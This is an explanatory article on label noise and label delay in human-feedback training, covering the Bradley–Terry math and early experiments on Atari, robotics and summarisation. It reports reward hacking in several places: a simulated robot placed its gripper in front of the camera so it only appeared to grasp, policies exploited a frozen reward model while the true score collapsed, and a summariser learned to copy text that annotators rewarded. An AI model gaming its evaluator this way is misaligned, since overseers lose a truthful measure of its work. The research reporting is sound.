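# Label noise and label delay in human feedback pipelines

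## Preference labels, label noise and label delay

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of the models' outputs. Developers of language models use it for qualities such as clarity or tone, which readers recognise easily but nobody can write down as a formula. Its basic unit of data is the preference label, a record of which answer a person judged best out of two or more answers to the same prompt. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives a reason for collecting comparisons: people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good answer themselves.

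Preference labels have two recurring defects. Label noise is any difference between the recorded label and the judgment the developers meant to capture. Label delay is the time, or the number of model updates, between producing an answer and using its label in training. The defects are connected because most ways of catching a wrong label, such as asking a second person, take time, and the model may change in the meantime.

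### One comparison from prompt to policy

Lambert describes the basic RLHF pipeline in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference labels and use them to train a reward model, a second model that scores each answer. Finally, they train the language model, called the policy in this step, to produce answers that score well.

A real item makes the path easier to follow. It comes from MultiPref, a public dataset of about 10,000 comparisons that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, analysed for disagreement. The prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One answer takes 356 words to go through a numbered list of factors. The other takes 53 words and mostly comes down to "it depends on the recipient". In a training pipeline a pair like this goes through roughly the following stages:

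1. Someone supplies the prompt. This one leaves out who the gift is for and how much detail the asker wants, so disagreement is likely before any answer exists.
2. The current policy generates the two answers. Delay starts here, since the answers now stay fixed while the policy may not.
3. The pair waits for an annotator.
4. The annotator reads both answers (or skims them) and picks one. Most of the error enters here, some of it through the interface. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that allows no tie. Developers commonly reduce either to a binary choice for training, after which "barely better" and "far better" are the same record.
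5. Someone checks the work, for example by having a second annotator repeat it or by mixing in test questions, which are items with a known answer. A check removes some errors and adds waiting. It can also add errors, if the reviewer is the one who is wrong.
6. The developers train the reward model on all the labels they have accumulated, then train the policy against the reward model. From here on a wrong label survives only as a slight distortion in the scores.

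Small distortions can grow in the last stage, because training pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest, including answers that score highly by mistake. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* that this amplifies labelling errors rather than smoothing them out. In the extreme case, called overoptimisation, the score keeps rising while true quality falls. To limit this, developers usually add a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from that of the model it started as.

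### The Bradley–Terry model

Turning comparisons into scores requires an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly every pipeline uses the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the chance of preferring answer A to answer B depend only on the difference of their scores:

p = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give p = 0.5. A gap of 1 gives about 0.73, and a gap of 2.20 gives 0.9. Solving the formula for the gap gives log(p / (1 − p)), the log-odds of the preference.

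Developers fit the reward model by minimising, over all labels, the loss

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

This loss is small when the chosen answer already has a much higher score and large when it has a lower one. For each label, the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the score gap equals the probability the model gave to the opposite result. If the model gives A a probability of 0.9, a label for A produces a gradient of size 0.1, and a label for B produces one of size 0.9 in the opposite direction. These gradients cancel when nine in ten labels favour A, so the fitted probability settles at the share of labels that favour A. A wrong label on a clear-cut pair therefore produces one of the larger gradients in the dataset.

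Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the labels, without a separate reward model. It uses the same formula but replaces the scores with a scaled ratio of the policy's probabilities to the starting model's, so most of what follows also applies to DPO.

Bradley–Terry also has disagreement built in. If p is 0.7, three labels in ten will favour B without anybody having made a mistake.

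### Which disagreements are noise

Some errors are noise under any definition, such as when an annotator clicks the wrong button or stops reading at the end of a long shift. Pan and colleagues name fatigue, inattention and lack of expertise as causes. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of annotator disagreement, add that some annotators choose labels strategically to maximise their pay. The survey also cites a 2025 finding by Abercrombie and colleagues that annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. That figure is at best a rough upper bound on carelessness, because a careful annotator could reasonably choose either answer on a close call.

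Label noise from missing or misread instructions is different because better instructions can remove it. In *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* (2024), annotators sorted the answers of Llama 2-Chat, a Meta chat model, into categories such as full answer, partial answer and refusal. They disagreed on around 8% of items before written guidelines existed and around 3% afterwards. This was not an experiment, and the later items may have been easier or the annotators more practised, but the drop is in the expected direction.

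Systematic bias is more troublesome. Lambert lists biases toward longer answers, familiar formatting, strong openings, and agreement with the user's opinions. If the developers wanted annotators to judge content, a habit of picking the longer necklace answer on sight is noise. Annotators who share the habit all err in the same direction, so their errors won't average out, and a reward model can learn "longer is better" as easily as anything else in the data.

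When two answers are equally good and the interface forces a choice, each label is arbitrary, but labels collected in bulk should split about evenly, and a Bradley–Terry model turns an even split into equal scores. Near-ties cause harm when a pipeline treats a single label as firm evidence that one answer is better. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) separates tied comparisons, which give no information about which answer is better, from reversed ones, which favor the worse answer.

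That leaves real differences of taste or value, which seem to be common. Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, a dataset from NVIDIA. They sorted samples of these pairs by hand into ten causes of disagreement, and judged that over 75% involved causes such as verbosity, complexity or an underspecified prompt. Verbosity, the cause they assigned to the necklace pair, appeared in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample.

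The conclusion that most disagreement isn't error needs some care, because the study excluded pairs on which every annotator recorded a tie or only a slight preference, and arbitrary choices would be most common among those pairs. None of the ten causes of disagreement it lists is annotator inattention. Its "errors" category covers mistakes in the answers, such as invented facts, that some annotators caught and others missed. It would probably have classed an inattentive choice between answers of different lengths as a disagreement about length. Still, the study makes it hard to treat every dissenting label as a mistake.

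Whether differences of taste count as noise depends on what the developers were trying to measure. Suppose an annotator who likes detail sincerely prefers the longer of two correct answers, and most users would prefer the shorter one. That label is good data if the developers wanted to measure the spread of opinion among users, but it is noise if they wanted labels to follow a written policy such as "prefer the shorter answer when both are correct". A label can also be right when the chosen answer is bad, because, as Lambert points out, "chosen" means only better than the alternative, and both answers may be incorrect.

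### What random flips do to the scores

The simplest mathematical picture of noise ignores all these distinctions. It supposes that each label has the same probability ε, the flip rate, of having its preferred and rejected answers swapped. An observed label can then favour A in two ways. Either the true judgment favoured A and survived, with probability (1 − ε)p, or it favoured B and got flipped, with probability ε(1 − p). Adding them gives the probability of seeing a label for A:

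q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) uses this model. It can also be written as q − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½), which shows that flips shrink every preference's distance from ½ by the same factor, 1 − 2ε.

Take p = 0.9 and ε = 0.2. Then q = 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74. The true score gap is log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, but a reward model that fits the observed labels settles at log(0.74/0.26) = 1.05, less than half of it. Other flip rates give the following:

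| Flip rate ε | Observed q when p = 0.9 | Fitted score gap (true gap 2.20) | Largest gap the labels can support | Labels needed, clean data = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 2.20 | no limit | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.52 | 2.20 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 1.05 | 1.39 | 2.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 6.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 25 |

As long as ε stays below one half, the better answer still gets the higher score, but the gap between the scores shrinks. Small gaps are multiplied by about 1 − 2ε, while large ones are capped at log((1 − ε)/ε), because even a unanimous preference appears in the labels as a majority of only 1 − ε. When the policy trains against these scores, the reward is weighed against the KL penalty, so halving every gap has the same effect as doubling the penalty.

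The last column follows the rule 1/(1 − 2ε)². If each label for A counts as +1 and each label for B as −1, clean labels average 2p − 1, and flips reduce that average to (1 − 2ε)(2p − 1). At ε = 0.2, the signal is 0.6 times its original size, so the random error must shrink by the same factor for the signal to stand out as clearly as before. The error of an average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so this takes 1/0.6² ≈ 2.8 times as many labels. The rule is nearly exact for near-equal pairs but underestimates the number of labels needed for clear ones. At p = 0.9, the same calculation gives a factor of about 5.9, because clean labels on such a pair hardly vary and flips add variation as well as reducing the signal.

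Chowdhury and colleagues derive the same factor from bounds they prove on how far a trained policy falls short of the best one. They conclude that a noise-corrected form of DPO needs "roughly" 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many samples as ordinary DPO needs on clean data. The proof assumes a known flip rate that is equal for all pairs, a policy of a simple log-linear form and a starting model whose answers cover the relevant features well. It also compares two upper bounds, so the factor is a better guide to how the required number of samples grows with noise than to how many labels to buy.

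Equal flip rates are the weakest of these assumptions. With instance-dependent noise, the flip rate varies with the prompt and the answers. Pan and colleagues expect this kind of noise in preference data because complex or ambiguous prompts lead to more disagreement. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a separate flip probability for each pair from features that include the answers' lengths, their perplexity (how unpredictable the text is to a language model) and the reward margin between them.

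Uneven flips can change the direction a model learns as well as shrink the gaps. Luo and colleagues note that DPO can still learn the right direction when flips are unrelated to the answers' features and those features are symmetrically distributed, but a minority of flips tied to some feature can skew that direction. In their simulations, with flip rates from 10% to 40%, ordinary DPO had an average angle error of 0.38 under random flips and 0.59 when the flips followed a feature unrelated to the true preference, compared with 0.15 in both cases with correct labels. Extra labels don't correct a wrong direction, so the 1/(1 − 2ε)² rule doesn't help in that case.

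The arithmetic also depends on the reward model averaging over many similar pairs. But typical datasets have few labels per pair, and a large model can memorise the wrong ones. Lambert reports that developers usually train for only one pass through the data to avoid overfitting.

Individual flips are hard to find afterwards, even when the true scores are known. Luo and colleagues consider someone who knows the true score gap d of a pair, sees one label, and starts by assuming a 50% chance that it was flipped. That person's best guess about whether the label was flipped is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|), which is 10% for a gap of 2.20 and 50% for a tie. A single label therefore gives no evidence about whether it was flipped when the pair is tied, and little when the pair is close.

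### What agreement reveals about error

Developers rarely know ε. What they can measure is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two people give the same label. Suppose each item has one correct label and two raters err independently, each at rate e. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e(1 − e)

Solving for the error rate gives e = (1 − √(2a − 1))/2, where a is the agreement rate. Agreement of 73% implies an error rate of about 16%, and 63% implies about 25%. If one of the two raters is always right, every disagreement is the other's error, so 63% agreement implies that the other rater errs 37% of the time. The same agreement rate can therefore imply quite different error rates, depending on how accurate the second rater is.

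The conversion fails in several situations, all of them ordinary:

- The raters share a bias. Two people who both pick the longer answer every time agree perfectly, however often they are wrong.
- There is no single correct label. If 70% of competent people prefer A, two of them drawn at random agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of occasions, and the formula would report an error rate of 30% where nobody has erred.
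- Difficulty varies. Suppose raters never err on half of the items and guess on the rest. They agree 75% of the time, which the formula converts to about 15% error, when the true average is 25%.
- The interface offers a tie, which adds a third way to disagree.

The first and third make the labels look less noisy than they are, and the second makes them look noisier. One partial remedy, introduced by Dawid and Skene in 1979, is to collect several labels per item and estimate each annotator's error rate together with the hidden correct answers. Xu and Jurgens trace a large family of later models to this method and observe that these models assume one true label per item. The models handle differences in rater reliability well, but they still treat sincere differences of taste as unreliability.

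### Four sources of delay

The first delay comes from annotation itself, much of which goes through outside vendors. According to Lambert, teams must book annotators weeks ahead for high-demand subjects such as mathematics and coding, a typical contract lasts about six weeks, and data arrive in weekly batches. A team that decides it would rather collect data later, on a better model, often can't, because the vendor has already allocated its people.

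Quality checking adds the next delay. According to Lambert, calibration takes up most of the early weeks of a contract, and a team should expect to discard more of the early batches than later ones. Some of this delay therefore improves the instructions without producing usable labels.

Checked labels go unused until the developers next retrain the reward model. This delay can be short with online collection, in which annotators label the current policy's answers while training continues. With batched collection, the team labels a large set, retrains, and then labels a new set, so the first label in a batch goes unused until the team has labeled the whole batch.

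The fourth wait is for an outcome. An annotator can judge within a minute whether the necklace answer is clear, but nobody will know until the birthday, if ever, whether it led to a good present. Researchers on data streams, where a classifier learns from a continuous flow of examples, use the term "label latency" for the time between the arrival of an example and the arrival of its label. *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (Oliveira, Paiva and colleagues, 2025) ranks label latency as the least addressed of the field's main problems. The review doesn't deal with RLHF, but its definition applies directly.

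### Why updates matter more than hours

Labels are stale when they concern answers from a policy that has since changed, so measuring the delay in hours can mislead. If a team freezes its policy, waits two weeks for labels and then resumes training, the labels still describe exactly the model it is about to train. If another team gets its labels back in half an hour but its policy has gone through 500 updates in that time, the labels are stale, though they may all still be correct.

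Label delay does damage because the old labels cover only the kinds of answers the old policy wrote. Say those answers were between 50 and 350 words long, and annotators mostly preferred the longer one. The reward model learns this preference, the policy trains against it, and before long the answers run to 900 words. The old labels are still correct, but none of them involves a 900-word answer, so the reward model has to extrapolate. Collecting ten times as many labels on the old answers would not help with this, although a larger dataset does average out random flips.

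The number of updates only approximates how far the policy has moved. Five hundred tiny steps may shift its answers less than twenty large ones, and KL divergence measures the shift more directly. Data are "on-policy" in the strict sense when they come from the newest version of the policy, but Lambert notes that people who work with preference data use the term more loosely, for answers from the current family of models. He thinks such data matter a good deal for RLHF, but concedes that the need for them "is not well documented".

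A label's delay in hours matters when the correct judgment depends on the date. An answer naming the current head of government can become wrong overnight, and a revised guideline can reverse a label that followed the old one. In those cases the label is wrong even if the policy being trained hasn't changed.

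## Human labels for games and simulated robots, 2017–2018

Much of the early evidence on label noise and label delay comes from video games and simulated robots, because these tasks have a score. Researchers can hide the score from the policy, train the policy on people's preferences, and then use the score to measure its performance. They can also have a program produce perfect labels from the score and compare the results with those from human labels.

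*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind, used human comparisons to train policies on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Contractors compared pairs of one- to two-second video clips of the policy's behaviour. They could pick a clip, call a tie, or click "can't tell", which discarded the pair. The reward model scored each moment of a clip, and the Bradley–Terry formula converted the two clips' total scores into a probability that a person would prefer one over the other. The average judgment took 3–5 seconds, and a run needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

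The system consisted of three processes:

1. The policy acts in the game or simulator and trains on the reward model's current scores.
2. Software selects pairs of clips from that behaviour and sends them to a person. It favours pairs on which several separately trained reward models disagree.
3. The reward model trains on the labels collected so far.

The processes run asynchronously, which makes this online collection. A slow annotator doesn't hold up training but does make the labels staler.

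The planned labelling rate fell during training. On the robot tasks, a quarter of the labels were for the behaviour of an untrained policy. On Atari, the first 500 labels were, and after T frames of training the rate was roughly proportional to 5,000,000/(T + 5,000,000), so it halved by 5 million frames and fell to a third by 10 million. The reward model has to be decent from the start, or the policy learns the wrong things early, but it also needs some labels later, when the policy reaches new situations. For Atari, the team also trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that new ones would carry enough weight. By the end of a run with 5,500 labels, the reward model was no longer being trained on the oldest 2,500, even though most of those were presumably still correct.

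The exact shape of the schedule may not matter much. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark with simulated annotators, compared constant, declining and rising rates for the same total number of labels. Neither the declining nor the rising schedule brought a big gain in most environments. But all three schedules supplied some labels throughout training.

### Why the reward model assumed random answers

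Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random. If p is the Bradley–Terry probability of preferring clip A, the probability of seeing a label for A becomes

q = 0.05 + 0.9p

This is the earlier flip formula with ε = 0.05, since half of all random answers are right by luck.

The Bradley–Terry model already allows for mistakes on close pairs, but the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the score gap grows. At a gap of 10, the predicted rate is about one mistaken label in 22,000. People click the wrong button more often than that even when the choice is obvious, and Christiano and colleagues give this as their reason for assuming a constant error rate.

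With the plain formula, a wrong label on a pair with a gap of 5 produces a gradient of size 0.99, where the maximum is 1. Adding the random-answer term cuts this to 0.11, because the formula now allows for the label being random. At a gap of 2.20 the reduction is much smaller, from 0.90 to 0.58, so the term mostly protects the reward model from accidental wrong labels on clear-cut pairs. The team found the term helpful in early experiments, but none of the paper's ablations (tests that remove one component at a time) removes it, so it's hard to say how much it contributed.

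Having several annotators label the same clip does not protect against mistakes they share. OpenAI's 2017 post *Learning from human preferences* describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects. The robot learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. A second annotator watching the same clip would probably have made the same mistake. To fix this, the team added thick lines to the scene that made depth easier to judge.

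### Uneven labelling and the cost of human labels

Contractors signed up for time slots in a spreadsheet. They could start up to 10 minutes early or late for the robot tasks and up to 30 minutes for Atari. They also worked at uneven rates, so the human runs followed the declining schedule only approximately. On Hopper, a one-legged simulated robot, progress was visibly irregular. Christiano and colleagues attribute this to one contractor who departed from the usual labelling schedule, but this was a single run and they did not test the explanation.

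"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) suggests that contractors' uneven labeling rate on Atari may have concentrated the labels in narrow parts of the game. For example, a contractor who takes four seconds per pair can label 500 pairs in about half an hour. If the clips all come from a policy that can barely get past the opening, the reward model learns mostly about the opening. The policy may then improve for hours before anyone labels clips from later in the game. This can happen even if every label was correct and up to date when the contractor gave it.

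Human labels did somewhat worse than synthetic ones overall. On most Atari games, 5,500 human labels gave results similar to or slightly worse than those from 5,500 synthetic labels, and often comparable to those from 3,300 synthetic labels (40% fewer). On the robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, except on Ant, a four-legged robot, where they did better.

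How much random error would explain the 40%? Under the rule from the previous section, flips multiply the number of labels needed by 1/(1 − 2ε)². Setting this equal to 5,500/3,300 gives

1 − 2ε = √0.6 ≈ 0.775, so ε ≈ 0.11

For near-equal pairs, random flips alone would therefore need a rate of about 11%, over twice the rate assumed in the reward model. For clear pairs, with p = 0.9, a flip rate of about 5% would be enough. Carelessness could therefore account for the whole gap if most pairs were clear, but it would have to be much more common if most were close.

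Christiano and colleagues name three possible causes: labelling errors, inconsistency between contractors who worked on the same run, and the uneven rate of labelling. They don't estimate how much each contributed. The 40% is a rough figure, since it compares one human run per game with an average of three synthetic runs. There was also little reason to measure it more precisely at the time, because the 2,200 extra human labels cost around $16 per run, based on their estimate of about $36 in labour for 5,000 labels at the US minimum wage.

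On Q\*bert, the policy trained on human labels never beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing, which would make the label noise instance-dependent. On Enduro, a racing game, annotators tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, while the score counts only cars passed. These labels departed from the score but were not simply errors. They helped training because an untrained policy rarely passes a car by chance, and so rarely scores.

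### Correct labels from the start of training

In an ablation that isolates label delay, Christiano and colleagues gathered all the labels at the beginning of training instead of throughout. The labels were synthetic, so none was wrong, but they covered only the policy's early behavior.

The results were poor. The reward model captured only part of the true reward, and training against that part sometimes led to bizarre behaviour. In Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which produced extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. This is plausibly because a policy early in training constantly misses the ball and rarely scores, so its clips contain plenty of evidence that missing is bad but very little about winning a point. Christiano and colleagues conclude that people need to give feedback during training and not just before it.

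Ibarz, Leike and colleagues ran a less extreme version of this test in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). Across nine games, their policies started by imitating an expert player and then trained on up to 6,800 preference labels. The team then took a reward model trained on labels from every stage of a successful run, froze it, and trained a new policy against it from scratch. This was not significantly better in any game than training the policy and reward model together, and it was much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The new policy found loopholes in the frozen reward model, so its predicted reward climbed while the game score collapsed.

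This is overoptimisation. It happened even though the labels covered one policy's entire history, because the new policy reached states the old one hadn't. When labels keep arriving, annotators can mark down an exploit once it shows up often enough in the clips. Ibarz and colleagues also saw performance drop temporarily in some runs with ongoing labelling, especially when the labels were noisy, but they found persistent exploitation only when feedback was frozen.

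### Mistake rates of 5–10%

In the 2018 project, Ibarz and colleagues observed mistake rates between 5% and 10% in their human-labelled runs. They kept the assumption that 10% of answers are random, which amounts to flipping 5% of labels. This matches the low end of the observed range but underestimates the high end.

In a test of such errors, the synthetic annotator mislabeled pairs at various rates. Rates of 5–10% had only a minor impact in most games but a serious one in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player explores a maze of rooms for keys and treasure.

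That explains part of the poor result with human labels in Montezuma's Revenge, and the annotators' preferences explain another part. They marked down clips in which the character died, which the game score doesn't penalise, and the policy became passive. In Pong and Breakout they valued hitting the ball above scoring, so the policy sometimes benefited from missing the ball and getting an easy hit on the restart. These judgments were deliberate, so they count as label noise only if the goal was a high score.

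Human labels also arrived less often than synthetic ones. Synthetic labels came after every round of 100,000 steps, while human labels came about every six hours, or roughly every 12 rounds, when the policy had taken another 1.2 million steps. Ibarz and colleagues attribute the gap between human and synthetic labels to mislabelling and to differences in what people wanted, and don't discuss the delay. The delay may have been harmless, since 1.2 million steps is only 2.4% of a full run, but the comparison can't rule it out as a cause.

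Sparse rewards may explain why Montezuma's Revenge was so fragile. Ibarz and colleagues point out that sparse rewards produce fewer informative labels, because in most pairs neither clip contains any points. The rest of this paragraph is inference. Suppose that only 340 of the 6,800 pairs contain points and the rest are ties. If annotators turn 10% of the ties into arbitrary preferences, the dataset gains 646 meaningless preferences, nearly twice the number of real ones. If errors only swap winners and losers, the ties are unaffected, but each rewarding event appears in few pairs. An event that appears in just one pair then has a 10% chance of being labeled backwards. With three pairs, the chance that most are wrong is about 3%. An error about an early event could also block later ones, since a policy that learns to avoid a key never reaches the door the key opens.

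Private Eye complicates this account because its rewards are also sparse, yet Ibarz and colleagues don't single it out as sensitive to labelling errors. The agent's score may have had less room to fall, since even error-free preference labels did serious harm in that game unless the team added automatic labels ranking the expert's play above the policy's. The simulated-error experiment left out those automatic labels.

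### Later work on noisy labels in control tasks

Label noise had little effect in most Atari games but did more harm in some other settings. When Lee and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels in their simulated robot tasks, the two methods they tested often performed poorly. They trained the reward model with the plain Bradley–Terry loss, without a random-answer term, and started their policies without expert demonstrations. Either choice could explain part of the difference from the Atari results.

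*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tries to find bad labels during training. It sets aside labels to which the reward model gives too low a probability, and reverses those below one in a thousand. A label on a new kind of behaviour can get as low a probability as a wrong one, so the method starts with a tolerant threshold and tightens it as training goes on. It beat earlier methods in most tests with flip rates up to 30%, but it still needed more data as errors increased. On a walking task with 500 labels, its average return fell from 909 at 10% flips to 493 at 30%, and doubling the labels raised it only to 741. *PrefMoE* (2026) uses a version of RIME as a baseline.

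Cheng and colleagues also asked five students with no background in robotics to teach Hopper a backflip. Nearly 40% of the students' labels disagreed with a reward function hand-written by experts, but with RIME, Hopper learned to do consecutive backflips from 100 of these labels. The students' error rate was probably lower than 40%, because a student could reasonably disagree with a hand-written function for this trick. OpenAI reported that the one its own team wrote produced a less elegant backflip than human labels did.

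The same doubt applies to more recent figures. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found that human labels contradicted the task reward in 60% and 55% of cases in two datasets of a simulated hand manipulating a pen, and they describe the labels as exceptionally noisy. But random guessing would contradict the reward only about half the time, so carelessness alone is unlikely to explain the 60%. Either the annotators were judging something other than what the task rewards, or their choices were recorded incorrectly in the datasets.

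## OpenAI's summarisation projects and the move from continuous to batched labelling

Summaries, unlike games, have no built-in score, so when OpenAI began training language models on human preferences, the best standard its researchers had was their own judgment. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 language model on four tasks. Two were continuing a book excerpt in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and two were summarising CNN and Daily Mail news articles and Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. For the summaries, the team collected up to 60,000 labels per run while the policy was training, and each label came back in about half an hour. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), a team with many of the same people, switched from continuous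 labelling to large batches.

### The online labelling schedule

Annotators in the 2019 project saw a prompt with four answers and picked the best. The reward model therefore used a more general form of the Bradley–Terry formula. The chance of picking answer i is e^(r_i) divided by the sum of e^(r_j) over all four answers, where r_i is the model's score for answer i. With only two answers, this is the usual logistic function of the difference between the two scores.

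The policy trained for 2 million episodes, each consisting of one prompt, one answer and one score. Before episode n, the system was supposed to have this many labels:

l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀) × (1 − (1 − n/2,000,000)²)

N₀ is the number of labels collected before training starts and N is the final total. As in the schedule for Atari games, most labels are due early, with three quarters of those collected during training due by halfway through the episodes.

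Ziegler and colleagues attached three rules to the schedule:

- If fewer than l(n) labels have arrived, training pauses.
- If the system has requested fewer than l(n) + 1,000 labels in total, it sends out another batch. The aim is to have at least 1,000 queries outstanding at any time.
- The reward model trains once before the first episode and 19 more times at equal steps of l(n). Each time it starts again from the original language model and goes once through all the labels so far.

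### How far the labels lagged behind the policy

Spreading 60,000 labels over 2 million episodes gives one label per 33 episodes, so 1,000 waiting queries span about 33,000 episodes. The policy trained on 512 episodes at a time, so it could go through about 65 rounds of updates after writing an answer before training paused to wait for the label.

Retraining adds a longer delay. The 19 retrainings divide the run into 20 stretches of 3,000 labels, or 100,000 episodes on average. A label that just misses one retraining doesn't affect the reward model's scores until the next. If labels arrive only just on time, the newest label used to train the reward model is 1,000 labels behind the policy right after a retraining and 4,000 behind just before the next.

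These averages hide a large change during the run, because labels come more and more slowly. The following figures assume that all 60,000 labels arrive during training:

| Point in the run | Episodes per label | Episodes spanned by 1,000 queries | Episodes until the next retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 17 | 17,000 | 51,000 |
| Halfway | 33 | 33,000 | 106,000 |
| Last retraining (78% of the way) | 75 | 69,000 | 447,000 (end of run) |

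The policy therefore trained against a frozen reward model for the last 22% of the run. By the end, the newest answers annotators had judged for that reward model could be about 516,000 episodes old, a quarter of the run.

Some of the 60,000 labels were collected before training, which changes some of these figures. If N₀ were 10,000, the other 50,000 labels would be spread over the run. There would then be 40 episodes per label, 40,000 episodes for 1,000 queries, and a retraining every 2,500 labels. The last column of the table does not depend on N₀, because the retrainings always divide the labels collected during training into 20 equal parts. Retraining is therefore the larger delay unless the initial set was very large.

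### Why labels had to come back in half an hour

Because training pauses when labels run short, a slow annotator mostly delays training and doesn't make the labels much staler. With 1,000 queries out at once, 60,000 labels take 60 rounds, which is 30 hours at 30 minutes a round or two months at a day a round. The team could have sent out more queries at once, but finishing in two and a half days with a one-day turnaround would take 24,000 outstanding queries, or 40% of the total, which is close to working in batches.

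OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) gives the typical labelling turnaround as about 30 minutes. Scale AI, which supplied the annotators, describes the requirement as under 30 minutes at roughly 5,000 labels an hour.

Each label had to go to OpenAI as soon as one person had given it, which ruled out both of Scale AI's usual checks. Scale normally assigns several people to each task. It also holds finished batches back while it learns more about who is reliable, then relabels the doubtful items. For this project it relied on test questions instead. A few trusted annotators answered a sample of the tasks, and software kept the items on which nearly all of them agreed. The software then mixed these into everyone else's work and removed people who did badly on them.

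The test questions also became outdated as the policy changed. They all used answers from the original GPT-2, so at first annotators couldn't tell them from real tasks. Ziegler and colleagues note that the test questions became distinguishable once the policy's answers began to look different. They don't report that anyone took advantage of this, but an annotator could have been careful with the test questions and rushed the rest.

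Test questions also take time to identify a careless annotator, since one or two wrong answers are weak evidence. If an annotator starts guessing at noon and the software flags them at three, three hours of guesses are already in OpenAI's dataset, and the reward model may have trained on them. If it has, deleting the guesses would help the next reward model but would not undo the policy's training against the faulty scores. Ziegler and colleagues note that some of a poor worker's labels might already have gone into the reward model by the time the system identified the worker, and that they often noticed a drop in quality only after a run had finished.

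The most extreme error in the project came from a bug that reversed the sign of the reward, which is equivalent to flipping every label. The bug also reversed the KL penalty, so the text stayed fluent. Annotators had instructions to give sexually explicit continuations the lowest rating, and the policy learned to write only those while the team slept.

### Agreement between researchers and annotators

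The system sent 5% of queries to five annotators each. The total of 60,000 includes these repeats, so it covers only about 50,000 different queries. The repeats let the team measure quality afterwards, but didn't stop errors during training. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of 100 such queries themselves and compared the results for sentiment and TL;DR.

The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, while choosing at random among four answers would give 25%. They agreed with the annotators much less often in both sets of figures that Ziegler and colleagues report. In the main text, agreement between researchers and annotators is 38% for sentiment and 46% for TL;DR. The appendix gives those figures as the agreement between pairs of annotators, and lists agreement between researchers and annotators as 44% for sentiment and 38% for TL;DR. The appendix may be more reliable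 because it is more detailed and gives error margins.

If the appendix is right, the annotators agreed with each other (46%) more than with the researchers (38%) on TL;DR, but agreed more with the researchers on sentiment. One would expect this pattern if the people labelling summaries shared a habit that the researchers didn't have. The margins are ±2 and ±5 points, so the pattern could easily be chance, but what the policy learned is better evidence of such a habit.

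### How the policy learned to copy

When summarising, the policy trained on 60,000 labels copied whole sentences 71% of the time on TL;DR and 98% of the time on CNN/Daily Mail.

The instructions help explain why the policy learned to copy. They asked for a useful, accurate summary and told annotators to mark down information that wasn't in the text, but they didn't mention copying. GPT-2 already copied occasionally before this training, and a copied sentence is almost always true. When it used its own wording, it was usually inaccurate, and the researchers found only 6 of 30 of its summaries accurate on each dataset. A careful annotator would therefore often have picked the copied answer, and the reward model would have learned to score copying highly. The trained policy's summaries were accurate much more often, at 26 of 30 on TL;DR and 29 of 30 on CNN/Daily Mail.

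The problem described so far is a gap in the instructions, and the labels may be correct. Annotators also preferred the policy's summaries to human-written ones, 96% of the time on TL;DR and 84% on CNN/Daily Mail, but the researchers disagreed. They found the human summaries accurate and better at capturing the overall message. OpenAI thinks annotators wanted to work fast and could do so by following the rule "if the summary copies, then select it".

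That explanation is stronger for Reddit posts than for news. Stiennon and colleagues examined 20 cases in which their annotators strongly preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written summary. In 13 the summary left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article. News sites write these summaries as highlights for readers who have seen the headline, so the annotators often had good reason to mark them down.

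Continuous labelling could also have made the shortcut worse over time. Once all four answers are copied, a labeller who checks only for copying has no basis for choosing between them, so their label is close to random. This is an inference, because the agreement figures above cover only answers from the original GPT-2.

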